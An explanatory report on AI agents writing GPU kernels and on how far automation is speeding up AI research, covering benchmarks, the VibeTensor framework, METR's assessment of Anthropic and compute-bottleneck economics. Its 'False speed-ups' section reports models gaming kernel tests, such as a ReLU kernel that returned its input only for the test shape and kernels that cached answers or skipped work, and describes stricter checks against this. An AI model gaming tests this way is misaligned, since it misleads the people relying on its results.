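KernelBench, which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2025, became the standard test of how well models write kernels. Its 250 problems are 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 whole models, and it compares each kernel with PyTorch. The best systems now solve nearly all of them. According to *AutoKernel*, CUDA Agent beat PyTorch's compiler on every problem in the two easier groups and on 92% of the whole models. Meta reports that KernelEvolve produced a correct and faster kernel for all 250 problems.

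The first well-known use at a large AI company also dates from 2025. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent that found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication used in Gemini. This made the kernel 23% faster but cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%. Running 23% faster reduces a kernel's time by 19% (to 1/1.23 of what it was), so this kernel must have taken up about 5% of training time. On a run like the larger Olmo 3 model's, which took 56 days on 1,024 chips, a 1% cut would still save about 13 hours on every chip.

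AlphaEvolve also sped up a FlashAttention kernel by up to 32.5%. A year later, Google DeepMind reported in *AlphaEvolve* (2026) that it regularly used the agent to design its next AI chips, and that the payments company Klarna had used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna had probably tuned its model much less than Google had tuned Gemini, which would have left more room for improvement.

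Attention is a harder test because experts have already tuned it thoroughly. In March 2026, Nvidia researchers let an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 work on it for seven days without help. The agent explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 successive versions (Chen, Ye and colleagues, *AVO*, 2026). For the kind of attention that language models use to predict text, its final kernel was 0.4 to 3.5% faster than cuDNN, Nvidia's own library, and 5.0 to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, the newest open version. When tokens could also attend to later ones, the kernel was no faster on shorter texts. The agent then adapted its work to another common form of attention in about 30 minutes. It had FlashAttention-4's source code to study, so it was improving on human work.

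By November an agent could write an attention kernel without using any of Nvidia's kernel libraries. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) reports that the agent's kernels averaged 1.10 times the speed of the fastest available alternative on Nvidia's Hopper chips and 1.07 times on the newer Blackwell chips. The lead over open-source kernels alone was larger, because the fastest alternative was often Nvidia's cuDNN library. On Blackwell, cuDNN was still faster for some common tasks, such as processing a long prompt.

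### How much expert help agents need

Many of these systems give the agent reference documents, tools for finding bottlenecks and a fixed way of working. *JustGoal* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) tested an agent without these aids. The researchers gave Claude Code, mostly running on Claude Fable 5.1, a single short prompt asking for a kernel at least 1.2 times as fast as the existing one, written from scratch without looking at the existing code. The agent had to build its own tests, and the researchers later checked and timed every kernel themselves.

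The agent's kernels were faster than the fastest human-maintained open-source library on eight of ten operations, averaging between 1.14 and 2.34 times its speed. The table gives speeds relative to that library and omits five operations on which the agent's kernels were also faster than those of every specialised agent.

| Operation | Agent with only a goal | Best kernel from a specialised agent |
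|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-4, forward | 0.77 | 1.18 |
| FlashAttention-4, backward | 1.14 | None released |
| DeepSeek's sparse attention, forward | 1.66 | 1.72 |
| Mixture of experts, 8-bit | 1.79 | 1.80 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 0.99 | 1.27 |

The weakest result is on the operation experts have worked on most. The winning kernel for that operation came from Nvidia's seven-day run, in which the agent could read the code it was trying to beat.

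The researchers also ran a specialised system called KDA with the same models. On tasks with one fixed table size, its kernels were 0.95 times as fast as those from the bare prompt, but KDA helped when a kernel had to handle every size that an operation might need. The comparison may be unfair to KDA because its creators haven't published all of its prompts. The researchers had to reconstruct them, and their version did worse than KDA's published kernels.

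Results from a kernel-writing contest earlier in the year suggested the opposite. Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026) entered the contest for the Chinese company Baidu and found, as they report in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*, that agents directed by experts beat fully autonomous ones on every operation they compared. Newer models probably explain part of the difference between the results, since they need less direction from experts.

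### False speed-ups

Some of the largest reported speed-ups came from faulty tests. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI released the AI CUDA Engineer, a system for writing kernels, and later had to fix its tests. *Kernel Contracts* (2026), summarising the follow-up study, reports that some kernels had passed the checks with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. These kernels skipped work that didn't affect the test cases or stored the answers to particular inputs. With stricter tests, the average speed-up across 200 KernelBench problems fell from 3.13 to 1.49 times.

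Later models found similar loopholes. KernelBench's standard test uses random inputs between 0 and 1. ReLU changes only negative numbers, so the correct output for these inputs is the input itself. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever it had the shape used in the test. The kernel passed, with a measured speed-up of 374 times.

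A test with a loose tolerance can also accept wrong answers. For some problems, KernelBench accepts any output within about 0.0001 of the right answer. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) gives the example of softmax, which turns a row of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The rows in this problem are so long that the largest probability is 0.000004, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes. This matters even more if developers use the test as a reward in reinforcement learning.

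The original program can also be needlessly slow. Recent Nvidia chips can round numbers slightly to a format called TF32 before multiplying them, which makes large multiplications up to eight times faster. PyTorch users can turn this on with one line, but it was off in KernelBench's comparison. A model could therefore get a large speed-up just by calling Nvidia's library with TF32 on. KernelClaw's 7.68-fold gain came from a TF32 multiplication, so much of it may be due to this difference in settings.

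Zhang and colleagues turned TF32 on for PyTorch and added hidden tests with larger, smaller and negative inputs. The negative inputs expose the false ReLU kernel. Kernels by GPT-5.5, the best of seven models, fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times, mostly because turning on TF32 made the comparison fairer. The score used the best of five attempts, but the models could not run their kernels while writing them, so the result is weak evidence about agents that can test and revise their work.

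Other groups made their checks harder to fool. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) uses ordinary code rather than a language model to test each new best kernel on table sizes outside the benchmark and on extreme values. Large gains also trigger a check for memory errors. Yang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba measured how much of the running time was spent in code the agent had written. Kimi K2.6 passed on 23 of their 30 operations, but its own code, in the required language, accounted for most of the running time on only ten. On many of the others, it called existing PyTorch or chip-maker kernels.

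### Faster kernels inside whole models

The Alibaba team took its 30 operations from records of more than 10,000 chips serving real users. Attention took up 36% of their total running time, and the top five operations took up about 64%. Each of the other 25 took up 4% or less, so speeding up any one of them has little effect on the total. The team therefore weighted each operation by its share of the time and scored kernels against the shortest possible time, T.

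The best of six agents, GPT-5.5, reached 10.7% of the hardware limit. On a typical operation, none of the six wrote a kernel faster than the one already in use, although Claude Opus 4.7 came within 1%. The agents did much worse on compute-bound operations, where a kernel has to keep the chip's matrix units busy, than on memory-bound ones. Opus 4.7 typically reached 0.9% of the limit on compute-bound operations and 21% on memory-bound ones.

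These scores probably understate what agents can do now. The test used an unnamed non-Nvidia chip and a programming language that rarely appears in training data, and newer models have come out since. The team's own agent, which had expert notes, example kernels and a better search procedure, beat the kernels already in use on both attention operations it tried.

*FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' kernels in 11 complete models. Tested in isolation, the kernels from four of the five agents were on average 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast as those in common use. Inside the models, the average speedup was at most 1.25 times, after the researchers had removed every kernel that caused a failure. Language models ran within 6% of their previous speed. Their existing kernels were already good, and the agents' largest gains were in parts of the model that took up little of the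 running time.

Most sets of kernels also failed when installed unchanged. The researchers tried 110 combinations of kernel set and model, and only 22 ran correctly. Some kernels crashed on table sizes that hadn't been tested, and others didn't work with PyTorch's compiler. Kernels could also interfere with one another. Of 71 layers that agents had successfully sped up, 26 gave wrong results when agents had also written the smaller kernels inside them. When agents wrote each layer around the finished smaller kernels, they produced 80 working layers instead of 45.

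These tests also reversed the ranking of two agents, Claude Code and KDA, which uses the same Claude model with added planning and review. Claude Code's kernels were at least as fast as KDA's in isolation, but after the faulty kernels were removed, Claude Code's worked in only six of the 11 models, while KDA's worked in all of them. So a specialised system can still make kernels more reliable even where it doesn't make them faster.

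Meta reports the largest gains in a live product. Its agent's kernels let an advertising model handle over 60% more requests on Nvidia chips than a version that already used PyTorch's compiler and the chip makers' libraries. On Meta's own chips, another advertising model trained over 25% faster. Advertising models contain many unusual operations that no chip maker supplies a kernel for. In one example from *KernelEvolve* (2025), Meta's earlier paper on the system, fusing a matrix multiplication with the step that rescales its results gave speed-ups of 1.5 to 2 times.

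In other tests, agents also gain most where nobody has done much tuning. *JAXBench* (2026) compares kernels for Google's chips with the output of Google's XLA compiler. The best speed-up was 1.44 times for a common operation and 9.62 times for a rarer one. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (2026) reports an average speed-up of 9.3 times on a new AI chip. Its three kernels gained 4.6, 14.0 and 21.3 times, but all ended up taking 11 to 25% longer than the estimated minimum. The gains differed mainly because some starting kernels were much worse than others.

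### VibeTensor, a framework written by agents

A framework has to keep track of tables, memory and gradients across a whole training run, as well as supply fast kernels. In January 2026, Nvidia released a framework that AI agents had written in about two months. *VibeTensor* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that people set the goals and priorities but didn't review individual changes or run the tests. The agents tested the changes, kept those that passed, and reviewed one another's code. The PyTorch team allows code that no person has reviewed only in separate experiments.

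The core has 63,543 lines of code, and the agents wrote another 54,000 or so lines of tests. VibeTensor can be used from Python in much the same way as PyTorch, but it has its own memory manager and its own system for calculating gradients. A separate collection of agent-written kernels comes with it. On Nvidia's H100 chips, their speed compared with PyTorch's varied widely:

| Operation | Speed relative to PyTorch |
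|---|---|
| RMSNorm, which rescales each row of a table | 6.3 |
| Rotary embedding, which marks each token's position | 5.3 |
| LayerNorm, another way to rescale rows, forward and backward | 1.06 |
| Attention in a typical training set-up, forward | 1.54 |
| Attention in a typical training set-up, backward | 1.26 |
| Attention on small batches of prompts, forward | 0.67 |
| Attention on small batches of prompts, backward | 0.66 |

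The agents' speedup on RMSNorm is partly due to a slow baseline. Their kernel took 0.13 milliseconds for the forward step, compared with 0.82 for PyTorch. But PyTorch took only 0.47 milliseconds for both steps of LayerNorm, a slightly more complicated operation, on a table of the same size. PyTorch was probably running RMSNorm as several kernels and accessing memory between them.

These tests mostly ran the kernels through PyTorch, so they don't measure the speed of VibeTensor itself. For that, the researchers trained three small models with both frameworks. The models learned about equally well, but VibeTensor was slower every time:

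| Training task | Time relative to PyTorch, H100 | Time relative to PyTorch, Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence | 3.04 | 1.72 |
| Classifying small images | 5.76 | 6.15 |
| Predicting Shakespeare's text | 5.79 | 4.01 |

On H100 GPUs, for example, one step of training on Shakespeare took 81 milliseconds instead of 14. VibeTensor also made poor use of extra GPUs. Four GPUs, each handling as much data as the single GPU had, processed only 1.7 times as many examples per second as one.

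Xu, Chen and colleagues attribute much of the problem to what they call a "Frankenstein" effect, in which parts that each work correctly combine into a slow system. Their example is a lock in the code that calculates gradients. It lets only one backward calculation run at a time in the whole program, which is a simple way to stop calculations from blocking each other. But it also prevents unrelated calculations from running side by side, and fast GPU kernels sit idle while the program waits. Each part passes its own tests, and the agents had no early target for the speed of the whole system. The researchers don't measure how much of the slowdown this lock causes.

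Another fault appeared only after many training steps. VibeTensor added up gradients in a block of GPU memory without first setting it to zero. If the block already held zeros, the sum was right, so a short test could pass. In longer runs, the framework reused blocks that still held old numbers and added the new gradients to them, and the model's error began to grow. The agents fixed this by clearing the memory first, and added tests that run for several steps.

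The agents could find many of their mistakes by checking their results against PyTorch's. When their attention kernel's output was far from PyTorch's, for instance, they traced the fault to a mix-up between two kinds of logarithm. They also copied PyTorch's basic design and much of its interface. VibeTensor therefore shows that agents can rebuild a known kind of framework, but not that they can invent a better one, since they would have no finished system to copy or check against.

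Later work has also changed the tools that agents use. *CAKE* (August 2026) describes a compiler built to work with kernel-writing agents. An agent edits a structured description of the kernel, and the compiler identifies specific errors before translating the description into code for the chip. CAKE produced the Kimi Delta Attention kernel that ran 1.27 times as fast as the best open-source library. The agent given only a goal had merely matched that library on the same operation.

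## How much automating this work speeds up AI research

Agents can now write fast kernels and some usable training tasks, and they can change a framework's code faster than people can review it. How much this speeds up AI research depends on how much progress comes from better data and software, and on how much of researchers' time that work takes. It also depends on computing power, because researchers have to run experiments to test many of their ideas.

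### How much progress comes from data

Researchers often measure progress in training methods by the computing it saves. If an old method needs 100 days on a cluster to reach a certain score and a new one needs 25, the compute-equivalent gain is 4. Gains multiply, so a fourfold gain followed by a threefold gain makes a total gain of 12. In a widely cited 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues estimated the total gain for language models between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000.

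Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where this gain came from. They trained small models, removed one modern improvement at a time, and measured how much more computing the model needed. Most improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, made a much bigger difference. It replaced an older design called the LSTM, and its advantage grew with the size of the training run. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer to reach one level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating this trend to 2023 computing budgets gives a factor of 352.

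| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| Change from LSTMs to transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between the size of the model and the amount of data | 3.7 |
| Smaller improvements | 2.6 |
| All of these together | about 3,360 |

That leaves a factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000. Better data may explain part of it, but Gundlach and colleagues didn't test this. Relying on other research, they put the gain from data at no more than about 3. Because gains multiply, logarithms show each one's share:

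log 3 / log 22,000 ≈ 0.11

On these figures, better data accounts for at most about 11% of the progress.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Millidge argues from experience in the field that few new algorithms of the previous three years or so had a large effect, and that better data mattered far more than most of them. The main exceptions were midtraining and reinforcement learning with verifiers, both of which depend heavily on the data used.

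Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining model designs and public corpora from different years. The designs ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The corpora ranged from OpenWebText, a small 2019 collection of pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered one from 2025. Patel and Han scored each combination on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Between 2019 and 2025, better data raised scores by 12.0 and better models by 3.7.

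These two gains overlap, though. The newest design trained on the newest data improved on the oldest pair by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. If the gains didn't overlap, the 12.0 times from data and 3.7 times from the model would multiply to 44. Counting the data's gain first gives data 12 of the 15 times, and the model adds only a quarter more. Counting the model's gain first gives the model 3.7 times, which the data multiplies by about 4. Data's share of the combined gain, measured in logarithms, is therefore somewhere between half and nine-tenths.

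### Why the estimates disagree

The two studies cover different periods. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the switch to transformers. That switch makes up most of Gundlach and colleagues' total.

The two studies also measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss, and a corpus of clear explanations may not make a model much better at predicting ordinary web text, even if it teaches the model to answer more questions. Patel and Han used mostly multiple-choice tests, which probably favour improvements in data because corpus builders use similar tests to choose their filters.

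Both experiments were far smaller than a commercial training run. Patel and Han's largest models each took 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations to train, roughly a hundred-thousandth of what the larger Olmo 3 model took. Patel and Han point out that small models have little capacity and gain a lot from strict filtering, while a large model can absorb more mediocre text and needs more text than a strict filter leaves. Many changes in model design matter mainly because they keep a huge run from failing, and experiments this small can't show that benefit.

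Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM runs were even smaller, so their factor of 352 depends on extrapolating a trend to runs about 100,000 times larger. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, criticises this step. The trend may well change at untested scales.

The choice of baseline can also change the measured rate of algorithmic progress. A mixture-of-experts transformer, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, is about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at any size. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models therefore shows no further efficiency gain over an ordinary transformer after the initial doubling, but it improves by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run. Much of the measured "algorithmic progress",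 perhaps most of it, may thus result from companies buying more chips.

Epoch AI found published estimates of yearly efficiency gains in pretraining that range from 1.1 to 300 times. The Epoch author's best guess for training as a whole is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. At 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but their designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

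Epoch AI thinks that data and scale both contribute to progress. Data seems to explain recent progress better, because models kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little. Distillation shows how much compute data can save. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. However, some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

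None of these experiments covers post-training, where companies spend heavily on expert-written tasks and reinforcement learning environments. Patel and Han note that much of the past two years' progress came from reinforcement learning, so data's share of current progress could be well outside their range.

### Speeding up part of a project

Even if most progress came from data, automating data work wouldn't speed up a whole project by the same factor. Suppose this work takes up a fraction p of the project's time and AI makes it s times as fast. If everything else takes as long as before, the speed-up is

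1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Automation might make a fraction p of the work in a 100-day project s times as fast. If p = 0.4 and s = 10, the 40 days of automated work shrink to 4 and the other 60 stay the same, so the project takes 64 days, a speed-up of about 1.6 times. If p = 0.9 and s is still 10, the 90 days of automated work shrink to 9 and the other 10 stay the same, so the project takes 19 days, a speed-up of about 5.3 times.

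| Share of time that AI speeds up | Speed-up if that work is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if that work takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 45% | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |

The result depends much more on p than on s, and nobody has published a good measurement of p for researchers at AI companies. The closest figures are survey estimates for data scientists, 26% from Kaggle and about 45% from Anaconda, which would give speed-ups of 1.3 and 1.7 times. But these surveys cover ordinary data science and leave out most of the work on frameworks and kernels. A team that mainly builds reinforcement learning environments could have a much higher p.

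The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. Once a data experiment takes little work, a team may run ten where it used to run one. Some of those will lead to discoveries that the formula doesn't count, and others wouldn't have been worth the effort before. A large saving in time can therefore produce a smaller gain in useful results, or occasionally a larger one.

Much of a project's time is also spent waiting for chips to finish computing. In the data-selection searches by Ding and colleagues, training and testing took 57% to 69% of the time per strategy when a single agent coordinated the work. If the agents had thought and written code instantly, the searches would have run only 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast.

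### When chips are the bottleneck

Suppose AI gives a company ten times as much research labour but no more chips. Progress speeds up a lot if careful thought can replace experiments, for example if researchers can tell, without training on them, which of ten corpora will fail. But if every idea needs its own training run, the extra labour helps little, because the company's chips limit how many ideas it can test.

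Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power, companies use about σ% more computing power per researcher. A high σ means that one can easily stand in for the other. A σ near zero means that research needs them in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries. If L is research labour, K is computing power for experiments and a is the weight on labour, a standard formula for research output is

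R = (a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 1 the formula becomes R = Lᵃ × K¹⁻ᵃ, which economists call Cobb-Douglas. In the table, labour and computing power have equal weight, and computing power stays fixed.

| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times | Unlimited |
| 1 | 3.2 times | Unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
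| Near 0 | No change | No change |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for leading AI companies and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the main version, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so better automated researchers could speed up progress without many more chips. The other version accounts for the growing size of the experiments that matter and puts σ at about zero, which means labour can hardly substitute for computing power.

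If a company's chip supply and its largest training run both grow tenfold, its researchers have ten times as many chip-hours but can run no more full-scale experiments than before. Which measure is right depends on how many discoveries need a full-scale test. Whitfill and Wu also had limited data on wages and research computing, so their estimates can't settle the question.

Some discoveries only pay off in large runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses Gundlach and colleagues' findings to show what this could mean. The usual assumption is that capability C is the quality of the algorithms, A, multiplied by the computing power used for training, T. In the article's extreme alternative,

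C = min(A, T) × T

With T = 100 and A = 50, capability is 50 × 100 = 5,000. If automated researchers make the algorithms four times as good, raising A to 200, capability only doubles to 10,000, because the formula caps A at the value of T. The company needs more chips to benefit from the rest of the improvement. The article also suggests a more hopeful explanation for the same findings. Researchers may have invented algorithms that suit large runs because companies kept buying chips, and might have found other kinds if chips had been scarce.

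The two sides of this debate often start from different estimates of past progress. Epoch AI describes models of a "software intelligence explosion", in which better software produces better automated researchers, who then improve the software further. Many of these models assume that software efficiency has improved about threefold a year. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth argue that this estimate is too low. If progress was faster, past research effort produced more than the models assume, and automated effort should too. Epoch AI agrees that this correction makes an explosion look more likely, but says the models also leave out gains that depend on scale, and that including these makes an explosion look less likely. It calls the evidence for the compute bottleneck suggestive but shaky.

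Data and kernel work may suffer less from this bottleneck than the search for new model designs. A faster kernel saves chip time directly, although AlphaEvolve's best-known kernel cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted by Patel and Han, said that many past improvements in data seem like ones automated researchers could find by training on different corpora and comparing the results. Teams already make many of these comparisons with small models, but the best data for a small model isn't always the best for a large one, as AutoData's changing rankings show.

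People can be the bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates the most that research capacity can grow when AI can do only a fraction α of research tasks, however many chips it has. If L is the human labour available and σ is less than 1, the ceiling is

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

In this formula, σ measures how well extra work on one research task can make up for a shortage of work on another. With α = 0.9 and σ near zero, the ceiling is 10 times the capacity of people alone, the same limit that the partial speed-up formula gives for p = 0.9. With σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 100 times, because extra automated work can partly make up for scarce human work. If AI can do only 40% of the tasks (α = 0.4), the ceiling is 1.7 times with σ near zero and 2.8 times with σ = 0.5.

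### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Measuring acceleration avoids some of these assumptions. The most detailed measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not get unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

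METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

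METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Its guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably contributed when it began in late 2025. If AI supplied 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it alone would have raised the pace to

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have settled the question.

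In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

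Commenting on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused this speedup. Anthropic's scores began rising faster, by a similar factor, a year or so later, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

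This explanation fits the public scores about as well as METR's, so the public data alone isn't enough to choose between them. METR partly agrees, since it thinks other causes were at work in late 2025, but it bases its view of the current pace on evidence that isn't public.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled overall progress, it must have more than doubled the speed of researchers' own work. Cotra (2026) explains the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

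Overall progress comes from better methods and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If compute still contributes one, doubling the total to four requires methods to contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. If methods had contributed two-thirds of the old total, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for some uncertainty.

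Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two have equal weights and σ = 1, output grows with the square root of labour, so speeding up research 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff say informally that internal models speed them up about 12 times.

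How much automation speeds up AI research depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited labour could at most double the pace at which methods improve, so AI couldn't have tripled it just by doing researchers' work. Either labour and computing power can replace each other more easily than that, AI also helps researchers get more from each experiment, or something besides AI caused part of the acceleration.

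The 12-times figure reported by staff is also weaker evidence than it seems. In May 2026, METR criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report. METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and pointed out that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a different kind of measurement, its models' pretraining loss. This is the average of −log P, where P is the probability a model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. It is also called log-perplexity because, with natural logarithms, perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

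In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies use this measure in shared safety standards, and released OpenAI's figures in the post "Perplexity and Intelligence". He explained that shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh the drawback of informing competitors (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5. The models were tested on code from OpenAI that was kept out of their training data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

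This doesn't mean that research became seven times as fast, because OpenAI may have fixed old problems and used more chips at the same time. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI then trained larger models in quick succession, the loss would drop sharply even if people had done all the research. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but thinks any other should have to be more convincing.

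The change at OpenAI also doesn't show up in two indexes of general capability, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use extra output. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but on a benchmark the model can write pages of reasoning before it answers.

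Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released the company's loss curve in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but warns that it leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows.

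Loss is useful for studying pretraining data because post-training data, such as expert-written tasks, can't affect it. But OpenAI measures loss on code, so adding more or better code to the training corpus could lower it without improving the model as much at other tasks. The published figures don't show how much of the fall in loss came from data, model design or extra chips.

### Why a share of code is not a speed-up

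AI companies also often report how much of their code AI writes. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. The share at leading AI companies has grown a lot since then. This share shows how widely people use AI tools, but not how much time the tools save.

Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code. AI now writes 90% of it, and she writes the rest in 2 hours. If she also spends 8 hours explaining what she wants and checking the results, coding takes 10 hours instead of 20. Coding was half her work (p = 0.5) and now goes twice as fast (s = 2), so her work overall goes only 1.3 times as fast, even though AI writes 90% of her code. If explaining and checking took 18 hours, she would save no time. An agent may also write more lines than a person would for the same job, which raises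 AI's share of the code without adding anything useful.

In 2025, METR measured the effect on time in a randomised trial where experienced open-source developers did some of their tasks with AI tools and others without. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, yet the developers thought it was making them faster. When METR gave a small set of the trial's tasks to an AI agent, the agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed human review.

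The trial tested early-2025 tools on one kind of work, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about today's much stronger agents. The developers' mistake still matters because many newer claims of large speed-ups, including the 12-times estimate from Anthropic's staff, also rest on people's impressions. Nobody has published a comparable trial of researchers inside an AI company, where the tools may help more or less with private code and large training runs than they did with open-source work.

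### How much comes from data work and tools

None of these measurements separates data work and tooling from the rest of AI research. METR's figure covers everything Anthropic does to improve its models. The evidence that Anthropic removed, which isn't public, may contain such a breakdown.

Suppose better methods and more training compute each used to supply half of overall progress, and AI has doubled the rate at which data improves while everything else continues as before. As a rough calculation, overall progress would be about 1.06 times as fast if data supplied 11% of the progress in methods, and 1.45 times as fast if it supplied 90%. Faster data work would then explain between about 6% and 50% of the speedup to 1.9 times in Anthropic's index. The 90% comes from small pretraining experiments, and the 11% combines two estimates from other research that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test.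 An index of benchmark scores may also not rise in step with this kind of progress, so the real figure could fall outside that range.

The effect of tools is even harder to separate from other causes of faster progress. A kernel that cuts training time by 1% has about the same effect as 1% more chips. A coding agent that fixes a broken data pipeline may save a researcher a week, but the company would see only that the next model was finished sooner.

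A company could measure part of this by repeating Patel and Han's experiment on its own models. It would train last year's design on this year's data and this year's design on last year's data, then compare both with the originals. This would show how much of a year's progress in pretraining came from data. To find out how much of that contribution was due to AI, the company would also need a record of which data decisions its agents made and what its staff would have chosen instead.

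## When automating this work becomes self-improvement

METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, but that doesn't mean progress will keep speeding up. The pace could level off or fall, even with AI systems helping to build every new model, if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI's ability to find them.

### What the term means

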